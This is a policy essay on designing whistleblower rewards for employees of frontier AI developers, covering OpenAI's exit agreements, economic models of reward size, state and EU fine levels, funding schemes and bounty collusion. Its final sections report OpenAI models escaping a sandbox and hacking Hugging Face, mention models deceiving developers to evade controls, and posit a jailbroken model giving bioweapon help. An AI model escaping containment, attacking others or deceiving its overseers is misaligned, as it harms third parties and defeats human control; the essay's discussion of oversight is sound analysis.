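A contract can increase what an insider loses by speaking out and also take away the reward. OpenAI generally asked departing staff to sign an exit agreement that barred them from mentioning that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, risking vested equity that made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth, according to AIWI.

On May 18, 2024, the day after Vox published an investigation, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity. OpenAI then told former employees that it had never done so, dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit agreement and promised to release most of the people who had signed it. Altman said he hadn't known about the terms that let the company take back equity, but Vox reported evidence that senior leaders, including him, had approved them.

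Kokotajlo seems to have kept his equity, but he had to choose without knowing that OpenAI would back down. C is the loss a person expects when deciding whether to report. Similarly, legal protection encourages reports only if employees believe it will work.

In July 2024, whistleblowers from OpenAI complained to the SEC that the company's agreements broke federal whistleblower law. *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections*, by Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, the law firm that represented them, lists among the main allegations that employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and that they had to waive the compensation Congress intended for whistleblowers. These allegations come from one side, and the SEC has not publicly disclosed any action on the complaint. An employee who believed she had signed away any award would treat R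 as zero, however generous the programme, and only her moral motive could outweigh what she would lose by reporting.

OpenAI's change of policy did not change the law, and Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that OpenAI or any other frontier developer could still propose similarly broad restrictions. They think courts might refuse to enforce such terms against a genuine whistleblower, but the threat of a lawsuit could still keep people quiet. A law that created AI rewards would therefore need to say that employees can't sign away their right to a reward, and require employers to tell them so.

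### The best reward for society

A reward that persuades one engineer to report isn't necessarily the best one for the public to offer. *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards* (Givati, 2016) models an employer who may break the law and an employee who may report it. The employee suffers personally if she reports, and she could also make a false report, which might succeed. The employer obeys the law when the expected penalty is larger than the gain from breaking it, and a higher reward increases the expected penalty by making a report more likely.

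In a hypothetical case simpler than Givati's model, a company could gain $10 million by skipping a required safety test but would face a $40 million fine if someone reported it successfully. The company will run the test if the chance of a fine is above 25 percent. One employee knows about the plan. She has no moral motive, and her personal cost of reporting is equally likely to be any amount from zero to $4 million. If true reports always succeed, a reward just above $1 million is enough to make the company run the test, because the chance that her cost is below the reward is then slightly above 25 percent.

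If the fine is only $15 million, the chance of a fine must be above 67 percent to deter the company, so the reward has to rise to about $2.7 million. If only half of true reports succeed, the company facing the $40 million fine will obey only if the reward is above $4 million. No reward can deter the company facing the $15 million fine, because the expected fine would be just $7.5 million even if the employee always reported.

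In a follow-up, *Of Snitches and Riches* (2017), Givati concludes that the best reward rises with the violator's gain relative to the sanction, the whistleblower's personal cost, and the chance that a true report will fail. A minor violation may need a larger reward than a serious one because the law often sets a lower fine for it. Young employees at a start-up may need a larger reward than car workers close to retirement because they have more future earnings to lose. He found that the rules the SEC and the tax authorities used to set awards included none of these factors.

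If the fine falls and the violator's gain stays the same, Givati's reasoning implies that the reward should rise, but a reward set at 30 percent of the fine would fall. This is a serious problem for AI, where some laws cap fines at sums that are tiny compared with a developer's revenue.

Beri and Baker argue for generous rewards in AI partly because whistleblowers stand to lose so much personally. But according to Givati, larger losses justify a larger reward only up to a point. When the losses would be very large, it is better to offer no reward and tolerate the violation than to have someone suffer them.

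This limit probably matters less for AI than the size of the salaries suggests. When an engineer is dismissed, the value of her unvested shares goes to the company's other shareholders. She may therefore lose $2 million while the loss to society, such as her months out of work and the stress, is much smaller. If her report could prevent a serious accident, the case for tolerating the violation is even weaker.

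*Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, by Spagnolo, Buccirossi and Immordino, concludes that rewards need to be larger where the risk of retaliation is severe, and that tougher penalties for false reports should accompany them. *Whistle-Blowing and the Incentive to Hire*, by De Mot and Mungan (2018), gives a reason for lower rewards. If rewards are available, a company may choose staff partly by how unlikely they are to report it, and lose some productive people as a result. An AI company might avoid applicants who had worked on safety or signed open letters, who are the people most likely to recognise a dangerous shortcut.

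### Why motives matter

The simple model treats M as a fixed sum, but its value may depend on what happens after the report. *An economic model of whistle-blower policy* (Heyes and Kapur, 2009) compares three theories of why people report: to clear their conscience, to benefit society or to harm their employer. It examines how readily a regulator should respond to tips and how harshly it should punish wrongdoers, and finds that the best policy depends on which theory is right. The best policy generally involves neither the highest possible penalties nor routine pursuit of every complaint, even if pursuing complaints costs nothing. The model doesn't include rewards, so it gives no formula for how R should vary with motive.

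The three motives would still affect the engineer's decision differently. If she wants a clear conscience, she may get most of M by sending the report, whatever the authority does with it. If she wants to prevent harm, she gets M only if someone acts on the report. If she values preventing a dangerous release at $3 million but sees only a 20 percent chance that her report will stop it, her moral motive is worth $600,000. A better-staffed office could raise that figure without spending more on rewards. If she wants to hurt her employer, a larger fine will attract her even if she receives none of it.

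### When many people know

A reward doesn't have to persuade everyone who knows about the misconduct, since one good report may be enough. Suppose n insiders know, and each has the same chance p of reporting, independently of the others. The chance that a given person stays silent is 1 − p, so the chance that all of them do is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one report is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

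If 100 insiders know a secret, the chance that at least one reports it is 63 percent if each independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting, and 95 percent if each has a 3 percent chance. A reward that most employees ignored could therefore still make a secret very hard to keep. But if only ten people know and each has a 3 percent chance of reporting, the chance of a report is only 26 percent, and a company can limit who sees the results of a sensitive test.

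The formula overstates the chance that at least one insider reports, because colleagues don't decide independently. They have the same managers, lawyers and contracts, and may all believe that no agency will listen. Suppose that in half of all companies nobody would ever report, while in the other half each employee has a 2 percent chance of reporting. The average is still 1 percent, but the chance of at least one report among 100 insiders falls from 63 to 43 percent. People may also keep quiet because they expect a colleague to take the risk.

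OpenAI's exit agreements are an example of shared silence. AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed them, and the terms seem to date from 2017. If 500 people had each had an independent 1 percent chance of revealing the terms, the chance that all of them stayed silent would have been below 1 percent. Yet the public didn't learn the scope of the restrictions until Kokotajlo spoke in 2024. Everyone who signed had made the same promise under the same financial threat, and some may not have seen the terms as wrongdoing. Others joined Kokotajlo within weeks, including six people who signed the *Right to Warn* letter anonymously. One disclosure can evidently encourage others, but that doesn't make the first disclosure more likely.

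### Could payment weaken moral motives?

The calculation so far assumes that offering money leaves M unchanged. Critics object that payment can turn a moral act into a transaction in the eyes of both the whistleblower and her colleagues. If the engineer values doing right at $1.5 million and the offer of a reward reduces this to $1 million, the first $500,000 of expected reward only replaces what she has lost. At a one in ten chance of payment, it takes a $5 million reward to make up that loss, so a smaller one could give her less reason to report than no reward at all.

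Laboratory evidence partly supports both sides. In *Motivating Whistleblowers*, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo tested how money and expected social approval or disapproval affect people's willingness to report law-breaking that benefits a firm at the public's expense. Financial rewards significantly increased reporting and did not substantially weaken the influence of expected social judgment. The wider set of experiments that Beri and Baker cite gives mixed results on whether rewards weaken moral motives, but the overall increase in reporting matters more to a government that wants more reports.

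Experiments of this kind can't reproduce the choice facing someone with $2 million of equity at risk. The stakes in a laboratory are small, and participants don't have to find another job in the same industry afterwards. When C is larger, fewer people will report on moral grounds alone, so a reward has fewer unpaid reports to discourage. This suggests that the objection is weakest for highly paid staff and strongest where C is small.

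Reporting a problem to a manager is usually one of the easier options. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How External Whistleblower Rewards Affect Internal Reporting* (2018) notes that most whistleblowers go to their employer first, even when they don't have to do so to qualify for a reward. In its economic model, an excessive reward could outweigh their other reasons for reporting internally and lead them straight to the authorities. Bypassing the company would be a loss if it would have fixed the problem quickly, but not if its managers already knew about the danger and had decided to ignore it.

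## Paying rewards when the fines are small

Suppose a frontier developer in California promises to test each new model for dangerous capabilities, then skips a test to release a model sooner. An engineer reports this, and the state sues the company and wins. The maximum fine for that violation is $1 million. A reward of 10 to 30 percent of the fine would give the engineer between $100,000 and $300,000, although she may be risking millions. Under the SEC's rules she would get nothing, because the sanctions in a case must total more than $1 million.

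### The fines in four AI laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for companies that train the most capable models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the three laws follow the same basic template. The penalty section of the first, California's SB 53, is reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025). It covers large developers that fail to publish or submit a required document, make certain false statements, fail to report a safety incident or break their own safety framework, the document that explains how they will assess and limit severe risks. The amended text of New York's RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, penalises the same failures but allows a larger fine for repeat violations. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the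 same maximum fines for Illinois's SB 315.

Article 101 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent breaches. The table applies the 3 percent to a hypothetical company with a turnover of $20 billion.

| Law | Fines possible from | Maximum fine | Reward of 10 to 30 percent | Reward under the SEC's threshold |
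|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | $1 million per violation | $100,000 to $300,000 | Nothing |
| New York, RAISE Act: first violation | January 2027 | $1 million | $100,000 to $300,000 | Nothing |
| New York, RAISE Act: later violations | January 2027 | $3 million | $300,000 to $900,000 | $300,000 to $900,000 |
| Illinois, SB 315: first violation | January 2027 | $1 million | $100,000 to $300,000 | Nothing |
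| Illinois, SB 315: later violations | January 2027 | $3 million | $300,000 to $900,000 | $300,000 to $900,000 |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | August 2026 | $600 million | $60 million to $180 million | $60 million to $180 million |

None of these laws pays rewards, so the last two columns show what a whistleblower would get if a legislature added an SEC-style programme. Only California and the EU could have fined anyone by late 2026. Actual fines may also be well below the maximum, since all three states base them on how severe the violation is.

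A case with several violations could lead to a larger reward. If a court found that the Californian company had skipped tests on four models and treated each as a separate violation, the fine could reach $4 million, and the engineer could get up to $1.2 million. But she couldn't count on a court ruling that way.

The state fines are very small relative to the revenue of the companies that would pay them. California and New York count a developer as large only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so the $1 million maximum fine for a first violation is always less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, it is 0.005 percent.

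A whistleblower also can't get around the problem by suing for the penalty herself, as she could under the False Claims Act, because in all three states only the attorney general can sue for it.

### Raising the fines

The simplest remedy would be larger fines, which would increase the reward and give companies a better reason to obey the law. But state legislators have recently been lowering maximum fines. New York cut its maximums, which were originally $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The original fines would have supported rewards of $1 million to $3 million for a first violation and $3 million to $9 million for later ones. The maximum fine in California's SB 53 also started at $10 million, according to a State Assembly committee analysis.

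An earlier Californian bill would have allowed much larger fines. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes its penalties as up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train a model for a first violation, and up to 30 percent for later ones. A company that had spent $1 billion on that computing power could have been fined $100 million for a first violation, enough for a reward of $10 million to $30 million.

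Illinois Attorney General Kwame Raoul, who will enforce his state's smaller fines, said at the law's signing ceremony that one could argue $3 million was not enough, but he called it a first step, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) call the state penalties "wholly insufficient deterrents" in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. They suggest amendments to Senator Grassley's bill, including a fine of up to 1 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue for each violation. For the company with $20 billion in revenue, that would be up to $200 million.

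However, this fine would punish retaliation against a whistleblower, not the dangerous conduct she reported. If the fine funded rewards, an engineer whose employer did not retaliate would get nothing, however important her report. The proposal would make retaliation much riskier for the company, as intended, but a reward programme would need a similar fine for the underlying safety violation.

Large fines also have drawbacks. A company will fight a $600 million fine much harder than a $1 million one, so the whistleblower may wait years for her share. And if the law defines violations vaguely, researchers may avoid useful work for fear of breaking it by accident. *The Catches*, from the pro-bounty advocacy site Extinction Bounties, suggests this may be the biggest concern about bounties, and notes that such fear could discourage AI safety research itself.

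Legislators who won't raise the fines could at least leave out the $1 million threshold, as the Senate did in the chip bill. They could also raise the whistleblower's percentage. Neither change would be enough for a highly paid engineer, because even an entire $1 million fine would be too small a reward. Larger rewards would require money from outside her case.

### Pooling fines and charging developers

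Rewards could come from a pooled fund, which collects fines from many cases and can pay a whistleblower more than her own case brought in. If an important report led to a fine of only $1 million, the fund could use fines from cases that began without a whistleblower, for example with a routine inspection. The chip bill's fund couldn't do this, since it would take in only fines from whistleblower cases.

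Pooling the money isn't enough. The SEC pays all its awards from one fund, but it sets each award as a percentage of what it collected in that case. An AI fund would need another way to set awards, such as grading how serious the violation was and how much the report helped.

The bigger problem is that there might be little money to pool. Suppose that in one year California, New York and Illinois each imposed the maximum fine for one first violation and one later violation. The total would be $10 million, enough for five rewards of $2 million if the states kept nothing. The pool would receive nothing in a year without fines, and one large award could empty it. The three states would also have to agree to share the money. An earlier text of Illinois's SB 315 sends the fines to an existing fund controlled by the attorney general, so Illinois would probably have to change its law first.

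A levy on developers would provide money before the first report arrived. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to pay proportional shares of the cost of administering it, and the earlier Illinois text contains a similar fee. Illinois would also let its agency recover a deficit from previous years. This would suit a reward fund, because the agency could pay an unexpectedly large award and collect the shortfall from developers the following year.

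Neither levy mentions rewards. A state might try to classify them as an administrative cost, but companies would probably challenge this in court, so amending the law would be safer. Suppose a legislature then set aside $50 million a year for rewards and split the cost among developers in proportion to their revenue. If their combined revenue were $100 billion, the company with $20 billion in revenue would pay $10 million a year.

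That is ten times the maximum fine for a first violation, and the company would owe it even if it had never broken the law. Legislators who agreed to cut fines to $1 million might not want to impose such a charge. A levy also does less than a fine to discourage violations, because law-abiding companies help pay for reports about their rivals. The state could reduce this problem by charging a violator more in later years, much as an insurer raises a driver's premium after an accident. The state would have to keep that surcharge modest, or companies would argue that it was really a fine.

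### A guaranteed minimum

With a guaranteed minimum, a whistleblower whose report led to a proven violation would receive her percentage of the fine or the minimum, whichever was larger. If her share were 30 percent and the minimum were $2 million, the percentage would matter only when the fine exceeded about $6.7 million. The state laws don't allow a fine that large for a single violation, so in most cases the minimum would effectively be a fixed reward.

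The main advantage of a minimum reward is that an insider could know the amount before she reported. A cautious person may prefer a known $2 million to a small chance of $20 million. But a minimum wouldn't guarantee that she received a reward. She might get nothing if the company settled the case without admitting a violation, so the law would have to specify which settlements qualify.

A minimum reward of $2 million would need another source of money besides the fine. If the fine were $1 million, the state would be $1 million short even if it gave the whistleblower the whole fine. That minimum would also be too much for a report that a company had published a document a week late. The legislature could limit the minimum to violations that increased the risk of a catastrophe, or set different minimums for different kinds of violation.

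### The Justice Department's fraud programme

A government could also pay rewards from appropriated funds. The US Justice Department began doing this for fraud on October 20, 2026, when it announced its Fraud Whistleblower Incentive Program, which covers healthcare fraud and fraud against benefit programmes run by several federal departments. Legal 500's *DOJ Launches Whistleblower Program Paying Up To $30,000 For Tips* (2026) reports that the Treasury is committing $25 million to the programme.

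Suppose a clerk at a home healthcare agency notices that her employer is billing the government for visits that never happened. She sends a written report through the government's fraud website, or through a lawyer if she wants to stay anonymous. She must cooperate with investigators, and her information must be original. If it leads to criminal charges, she can receive between $10,000 and $30,000 once prosecutors have made the charges public.

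The clerk doesn't have to wait for a conviction or a fine, and the programme sets no minimum for the government's losses. The Department of Justice says it will consider paying for tips about schemes that failed. Its older pilot programme for corporate crime, by contrast, covers only cases with more than $1 million in net forfeited proceeds. A&O Shearman's *DOJ Launches Fraud Whistleblower Incentive Program Offering Up-Front Rewards At Charging Stage* (2026) explains that the early payments are meant to make the amount and timing of rewards more certain. The clerk could still seek a larger award from another programme if the case later brought in a lot of money.

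She has no right to the early payment, though. The department decides whether to pay and how much, and she can't appeal or ask a court to review the decision. If all $25 million went to rewards, it would pay for about 830 at the maximum amount or 2,500 at the minimum. The programme has an initial term of three years.

President Trump described it quite differently when he launched it. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump, Vance Offer Americans Potential Cash Rewards for Reporting Fraud*, he said whistleblowers could receive 1 percent of the fraud they reported, with no cap and without any criminal charges. He also said he would personally decide who deserved a reward and that people would get their money immediately.

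The gap between the two versions depends on the size of the fraud. For a $50 million fraud, 1 percent would be $500,000, almost 17 times the written maximum. For a fraud of less than $1 million, the written terms pay more, because even the minimum award of $10,000 exceeds 1 percent. The clerk would be wise to rely on the written terms, which contain no percentage.

Events at the launch may have made the rules harder to predict. Nick Shirley, a YouTuber who had made a viral video alleging fraud at childcare centres in Minnesota, received a cheque, reportedly for $10,000. Inspectors had found the centres operating as expected, but one woman in the video later pleaded guilty to fraud. It is hard to tell whether he received the money under the written terms or because the president thought he deserved it. If an AI programme left its staff as much discretion, an insider with millions at stake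 might not trust it.

The programme's early payments would probably be a more useful model for AI than the amounts it pays. An award of $30,000 might persuade a contractor on an hourly wage but would make little difference to a senior engineer. Better odds of payment could matter much more to her. If early payment raised the chance of being paid from one in ten to one in two, an engineer who expected to lose $2 million by reporting would need a reward of $4 million instead of $20 million. A budget of $25 million would cover six $4 million rewards.

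An AI version would need a different trigger, because violating the state laws would alone lead to civil fines rather than criminal charges. It could pay when the attorney general files a lawsuit or when a regulator confirms that the information is accurate. The state would then sometimes pay for a case it later lost. But a whistleblower who had already received her reward would have no financial interest in the verdict, which might make her a more credible witness than one still waiting for a percentage of the fine.

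Public money can also run out or be cut in a budget dispute. Someone deciding today whether to report may not qualify for payment for another two years, and a three-year programme could have closed by then. A legislature could reduce this risk by guaranteeing that the state will pay any valid claim filed while the programme is open.

### Private prizes

A foundation or a wealthy donor could offer rewards without waiting for a legislature. A $50 million gift could pay for twelve rewards of $4 million, and the donor could also reward reports of conduct that the law doesn't cover. Gitau and colleagues mention that AIWI offers defence grants to AI whistleblowers. These grants help with the cost of speaking out but aren't rewards for information.

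Private rewards carry legal risks that government rewards mostly avoid. Employees of AI companies usually sign confidentiality agreements. If a foundation offered them money to send it internal documents, the company could sue the foundation for inducing them to break those agreements or for acquiring trade secrets. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects someone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. It doesn't offer the same protection to someone who sends the secret to a foundation.

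The foundation could reduce the risk by never seeing the information. It might promise to pay anyone whose report to a regulator led to a confirmed violation, and ask only for the regulator's confirmation. But the prize would then depend on the authorities again, and they might refuse to confirm anything about a confidential source. Insiders would also get no prize if no regulator had the power to investigate their concerns.

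A prize could also cause problems if the winner later testified in court. Federal law makes it a crime to pay a witness for testimony under oath, apart from certain expenses such as travel and lost time. A prize for information isn't necessarily a payment for testimony, but the defence would certainly ask whether it was. A prize that depended on a conviction would look especially bad. Companies could also accuse the donor of acting for a competitor, with some justification if the donor owned shares in one.

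The safest private prize would probably be one that nobody had offered in advance. A foundation could honour people years after they spoke out, when courts had dealt with the case and much of the information was public. Having promised nothing, the foundation would be hard to accuse of encouraging a leak. But an insider couldn't count on the money. A series of generous awards might eventually lead people to expect one, which would strengthen the incentive to speak out but bring back some of the legal risk.

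### Fine-insured bounties

In *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime*, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposes a far more radical way to pay people for exposing crime. He would replace police detectives and public prosecutors with private bounty hunters. A bounty hunter would pay to collect evidence and take the case to court, then receive a cash bounty if the court convicted the offender. Almost every crime would carry a fine instead of a prison sentence, and everyone would need insurance that could pay it.

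The insurance is important because many offenders can't afford a large fine. It would also give insurers a reason to prevent crime. Suppose an AI company faced a 2 percent chance each year of a $1 billion fine. Its insurer would have to charge at least $20 million a year to break even. If independent tests of each model cut the chance to 0.5 percent, the insurer could charge $5 million, so the company would save money as long as the tests cost less than $15 million a year.

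Hanson sets the fine and the bounty separately. The fine affects how hard the offender and the insurer work to prevent the crime, while the bounty affects how hard hunters work to detect it. In a follow-up, *Bounty Hunter Blackmail*, he suggests basing the fine on the harm divided by the chance of catching the offender, plus enforcement costs. For a crime that does $10 million of harm and has a one in four chance of discovery, the fine would be $40 million plus those costs. He expects the bounty to be much smaller. Competing hunters would tend to spend about as much as they could earn, so if the bounty were close to the fine, catching offenders might cost society more than the crime.

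Andrew Quinn applied the idea to AI in *Fine-Insured Bounties as AI Deterrent*. His version, which he calls a "hare-brained scheme", is simpler because the whole fine goes to the person who reports the offender. He imagines that Arkansas imposes a $1,000 fine on anyone who tries to advance AI. A project with 50 employees would then be worth $50,000 to any employee who turned everyone in, so a project would become riskier to join as it grew. Quinn says the $1,000 figure is arbitrary and that anyone who believes AI could end the world should want a much higher one.

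Quinn wants to stop AI development, whereas the state laws try to make it safer. Quinn's insurance mechanism could also work for a safety law, but it wouldn't solve the problem of small fines, because a large developer can pay a $1 million fine without insurance. Insurance would help mainly if legislators used it to justify fines that a company couldn't pay by itself, such as the full cost of a disaster. Even then, the fine couldn't exceed what the insurer could afford. Many jurisdictions also restrict insurance against punitive fines, because they want the offender to pay.

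Hanson's approach to bounties could encourage AI insiders to delay reporting. In *Expand Bounty Hunting*, an earlier post, he proposes a bounty that rises over time, so that easy cases cost little and difficult ones still attract hunters. But an insider who already had the evidence could earn more by waiting while the danger continued. Hanson also recognises that a hunter who sees someone preparing a crime may let it happen to collect the bounty. An engineer who learned of a plan to skip a safety test might likewise wait until the model was released. A programme that also paid for early warnings would avoid this.

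### When the company and the whistleblower cooperate

A reward can give a company and its employee a reason to work together. If a successful report costs the company a fine F and brings the employee a reward R, together they lose F − R. Their response depends on whether this difference is positive, zero or negative.

If the reward is larger than the fine, a company and a whistleblower can together profit from a violation, so Beri and Baker require the reward to be smaller. But their rule would keep the reward for a first violation below $1 million in all three states, which is probably too little for many AI staff. A guaranteed minimum of $2 million would break the rule for every first violation.

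If the reward R equals the fine F, as in Quinn's scheme, the violation becomes free. Quinn points out that someone who turned himself in would pay the $1,000 to himself. A company could do much the same by having a trusted employee report it and return the reward. If it had gained $10 million by releasing a model early, it would keep the whole $10 million. A genuine whistleblower might then have nothing left to report, because the state would already have punished the violation.

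A reward smaller than the fine only reduces what the violation costs the company and its employee together. With a 30 percent reward, a $1 million fine would cost them a combined $700,000.

These schemes would be less attractive to a large AI developer than the reward and fine alone suggest. The company couldn't go to court if the employee kept the money, and anyone else who found out could report the fraud. A proven safety violation might also drive away customers and investors. If the company would lose $50 million of business, a $2 million reward wouldn't make the violation profitable. Beri and Baker's rule could therefore be too strict for large developers, as long as the reward stayed well below the company's total potential losses. The rule makes more sense for small firms with no reputation to protect, such as the resellers in chip smuggling cases.

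Hanson would pay no bounty when an offender turns himself in quickly, but he would lower the fine. A state could do the same for companies that report themselves, which would give them an honest way to save money. It would still have to watch for employees who filed reports on their company's behalf.

A dishonest employee could also act alone. New York will require developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Suppose the employee responsible for the report deliberately misses the deadline, then tells the state that her employer broke the law. The company pays the fine, so she profits from any reward, even one much smaller than the fine. Existing programmes try to prevent this by excluding people who took part in the misconduct. The Department of Justice says that the SEC, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and FinCEN refuse awards to anyone who directed, planned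 or initiated it. The department's own corporate programme excludes anyone who meaningfully participated. An AI programme would need a similar rule, although it may be hard to prove that someone missed a deadline on purpose.

When the fine is much larger than the reward, the company has a reason to buy the employee's silence. Extinction Bounties describes a laboratory facing a $50 million fine for secretly training a dangerous model, while the person who discovers it could claim $10 million. If the laboratory offers $15 million for silence, the discoverer gains $5 million and the laboratory saves $35 million. Hanson thinks the law would have to ban such deals if the fine were more than about three times the bounty. SEC-style rewards always exceed that ratio, because they are 10 to 30 percent of the fine, which makes the fine 3.3 to 10 times the reward.

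A company can buy an insider's silence for even less when a report might not lead to a fine. Suppose one report in ten leads to a fine, and the fine under the EU's law would be $600 million. An insider entitled to 10 percent would receive $60 million if the company were fined, so reporting would be worth $6 million to her on average. The company's expected fine would be $60 million. Any payment between $6 million and $60 million would leave both of them better off, and a cautious insider might accept less than $6 million to avoid the risk of reporting.

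Hanson lists several obstacles to these deals. The company can't rule out that someone else has the evidence, or that the person offering silence is bluffing or secretly recording the conversation. She could also ask for more money later, so the company would want to spread the payments over time. It is already a federal crime to take money for not reporting a violation of federal law, but for violations of state AI laws, states would have to rely on their own rules against extortion and obstruction.

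A company may be tempted to buy silence even when the fine is small. A company facing a $1 million fine might pay an engineer $5 million to keep quiet if news of the violation could delay a stock market listing. It could put the payment in a severance agreement, where it would look much less like a bribe. A reward programme therefore needs a strong ban on agreements that stop people reporting to the authorities, even if the company pays generously for them.

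## Reports of conduct that is dangerous but legal

Suppose an engineer finds that, with a little jailbreaking, her company's new model will give users extremely effective help with making a biological weapon. The company releases the model anyway, and she tells the government. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* uses this example to show the main gap in California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees only when they report a violation. If the release broke no rule, that law wouldn't stop the company from firing her for reporting it.

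A legislature can close this gap by also protecting reports of danger, as Illinois does for employees in every industry. Rewards funded by sanctions are harder to extend to these reports, because a company that broke no law pays no sanction. Raising the whistleblower's percentage wouldn't help, and neither would a guaranteed minimum reward that required a proven violation.

The engineer would also face a legal risk that someone reporting a crime avoids. Unpublished test results could well be trade secrets, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act would protect her only if she were reporting a suspected violation of law. A programme that paid for reports of legal but dangerous conduct would therefore also have to grant immunity, or it would be paying people to expose themselves to lawsuits. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) recommends immunity from civil and criminal liability for all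 protected disclosures.

### How two laws define danger

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, now before the U.S. Congress, would protect reports of any "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths and doesn't limit how the harm might occur.

California's definition is much narrower. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) protects reports of a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety", but only if the danger results from a catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

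- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The engineer's report about biological weapons would qualify if she reasonably believed that more than 50 people could die. If the model gave expert help with conventional explosives instead, her report probably wouldn't qualify, even if she expected hundreds of deaths, because the law covers only harm that happens in certain listed ways. The Institute for Law & AI made this point about an earlier draft with a threshold of 100 people. The legislature lowered the threshold but kept a closed list. A report about twenty attacks that each killed ten people wouldn't qualify either, because the law counts each incident separately.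 Ganz and Koch recommend covering every kind of danger, however it arises.

SB 53 protects reports of lawful dangers only if they come from employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. California's general law would protect a salesperson who saw the engineer's results if she reported a violation, but neither law would protect her if she reported a lawful danger.

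The federal bill covers all employees and contractors, but it requires a "failure to appropriately respond" to the danger. Gitau and colleagues say that no other federal whistleblower law has this requirement, and they want Congress to delete it. They argue that a whistleblower would have to establish both the danger and the inadequacy of the company's response, and that the company could defend itself by citing any response, however cosmetic. The bill does protect anyone who reasonably believes that she is reporting such a failure, so she might need only good grounds for thinking the response inadequate. But the phrase has no settled meaning, and her lawyer couldn't promise her that a court would find her belief reasonable.

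A whistleblower protection law can define reportable dangers broadly at little cost to the public, because the employer pays, and only if it retaliates. In a reward programme, every report that fits the definition is a possible claim on public money. A legislature could reasonably protect reports under wording as broad as the federal bill's but pay rewards only for reports of dangers as grave as those in SB 53.

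### Making the conduct a violation

The most direct way to fund a reward is to outlaw the dangerous conduct. SB 53 does this indirectly by letting the state fine a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, though it doesn't tell developers which tests to run. An insider then has to show only that the company broke its framework, not that the model was dangerous.

Even that can be hard to prove. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated as a high cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of violating SB 53. The group said OpenAI's framework required special safeguards at that risk level against behaviour such as sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have introduced them. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it called the wording "ambiguous",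 and that the safeguards were required only if the model also had long-range autonomy. An insider who had reported the same facts could have lost her reward if OpenAI's reading was accepted.

SB 53 excuses a company's wrong statement about its compliance if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. It has no such exception for failing to comply with an ambiguous framework, although a court would still have to decide what the framework required.

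A company can also change its promises. SB 53 lets a developer revise its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that wanted to skip a test could remove it from the framework, and the engineer would have no violation to report. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which presents the Midas Project's findings, criticizes companies for writing the standards they are judged by. Large rewards for reporting broken promises would give companies another reason to promise less.

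Legislators could avoid this by writing the duties themselves, but they would have to anticipate what might go wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the attack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Most of the incidents that developers must report involve death, injury or catastrophic damage. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around controls, unless it does so during a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

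The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that OpenAI has since asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training. Governor Gavin Newsom gave state agencies until November 16 to recommend ways to expand the list of reportable incidents and have safety frameworks independently verified, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). If the legislature made such escapes reportable, a company that hid one could be fined, and the fine could fund a reward.

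### Using older laws

An authority can also try to show that dangerous conduct violates a law written for something else. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He alleges that the company created a public nuisance and engaged in unfair business practices by testing dangerous models without proper safeguards. His office is asking anyone with relevant information to come forward, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). No known programme would reward people for doing so.

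If California paid 10 to 30 percent of the penalties, the reward would be hard to predict. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reported that Bonta wants $2,500 per violation, and CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported that he has referred to 80 known incidents. If a court counted each incident as one violation, the penalties would be $200,000 and the reward $20,000 to $60,000. But a court might count violations differently. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), and those could be far more than $200,000. Still, an employee deciding whether to report couldn't have counted on the state suing, let alone winning.

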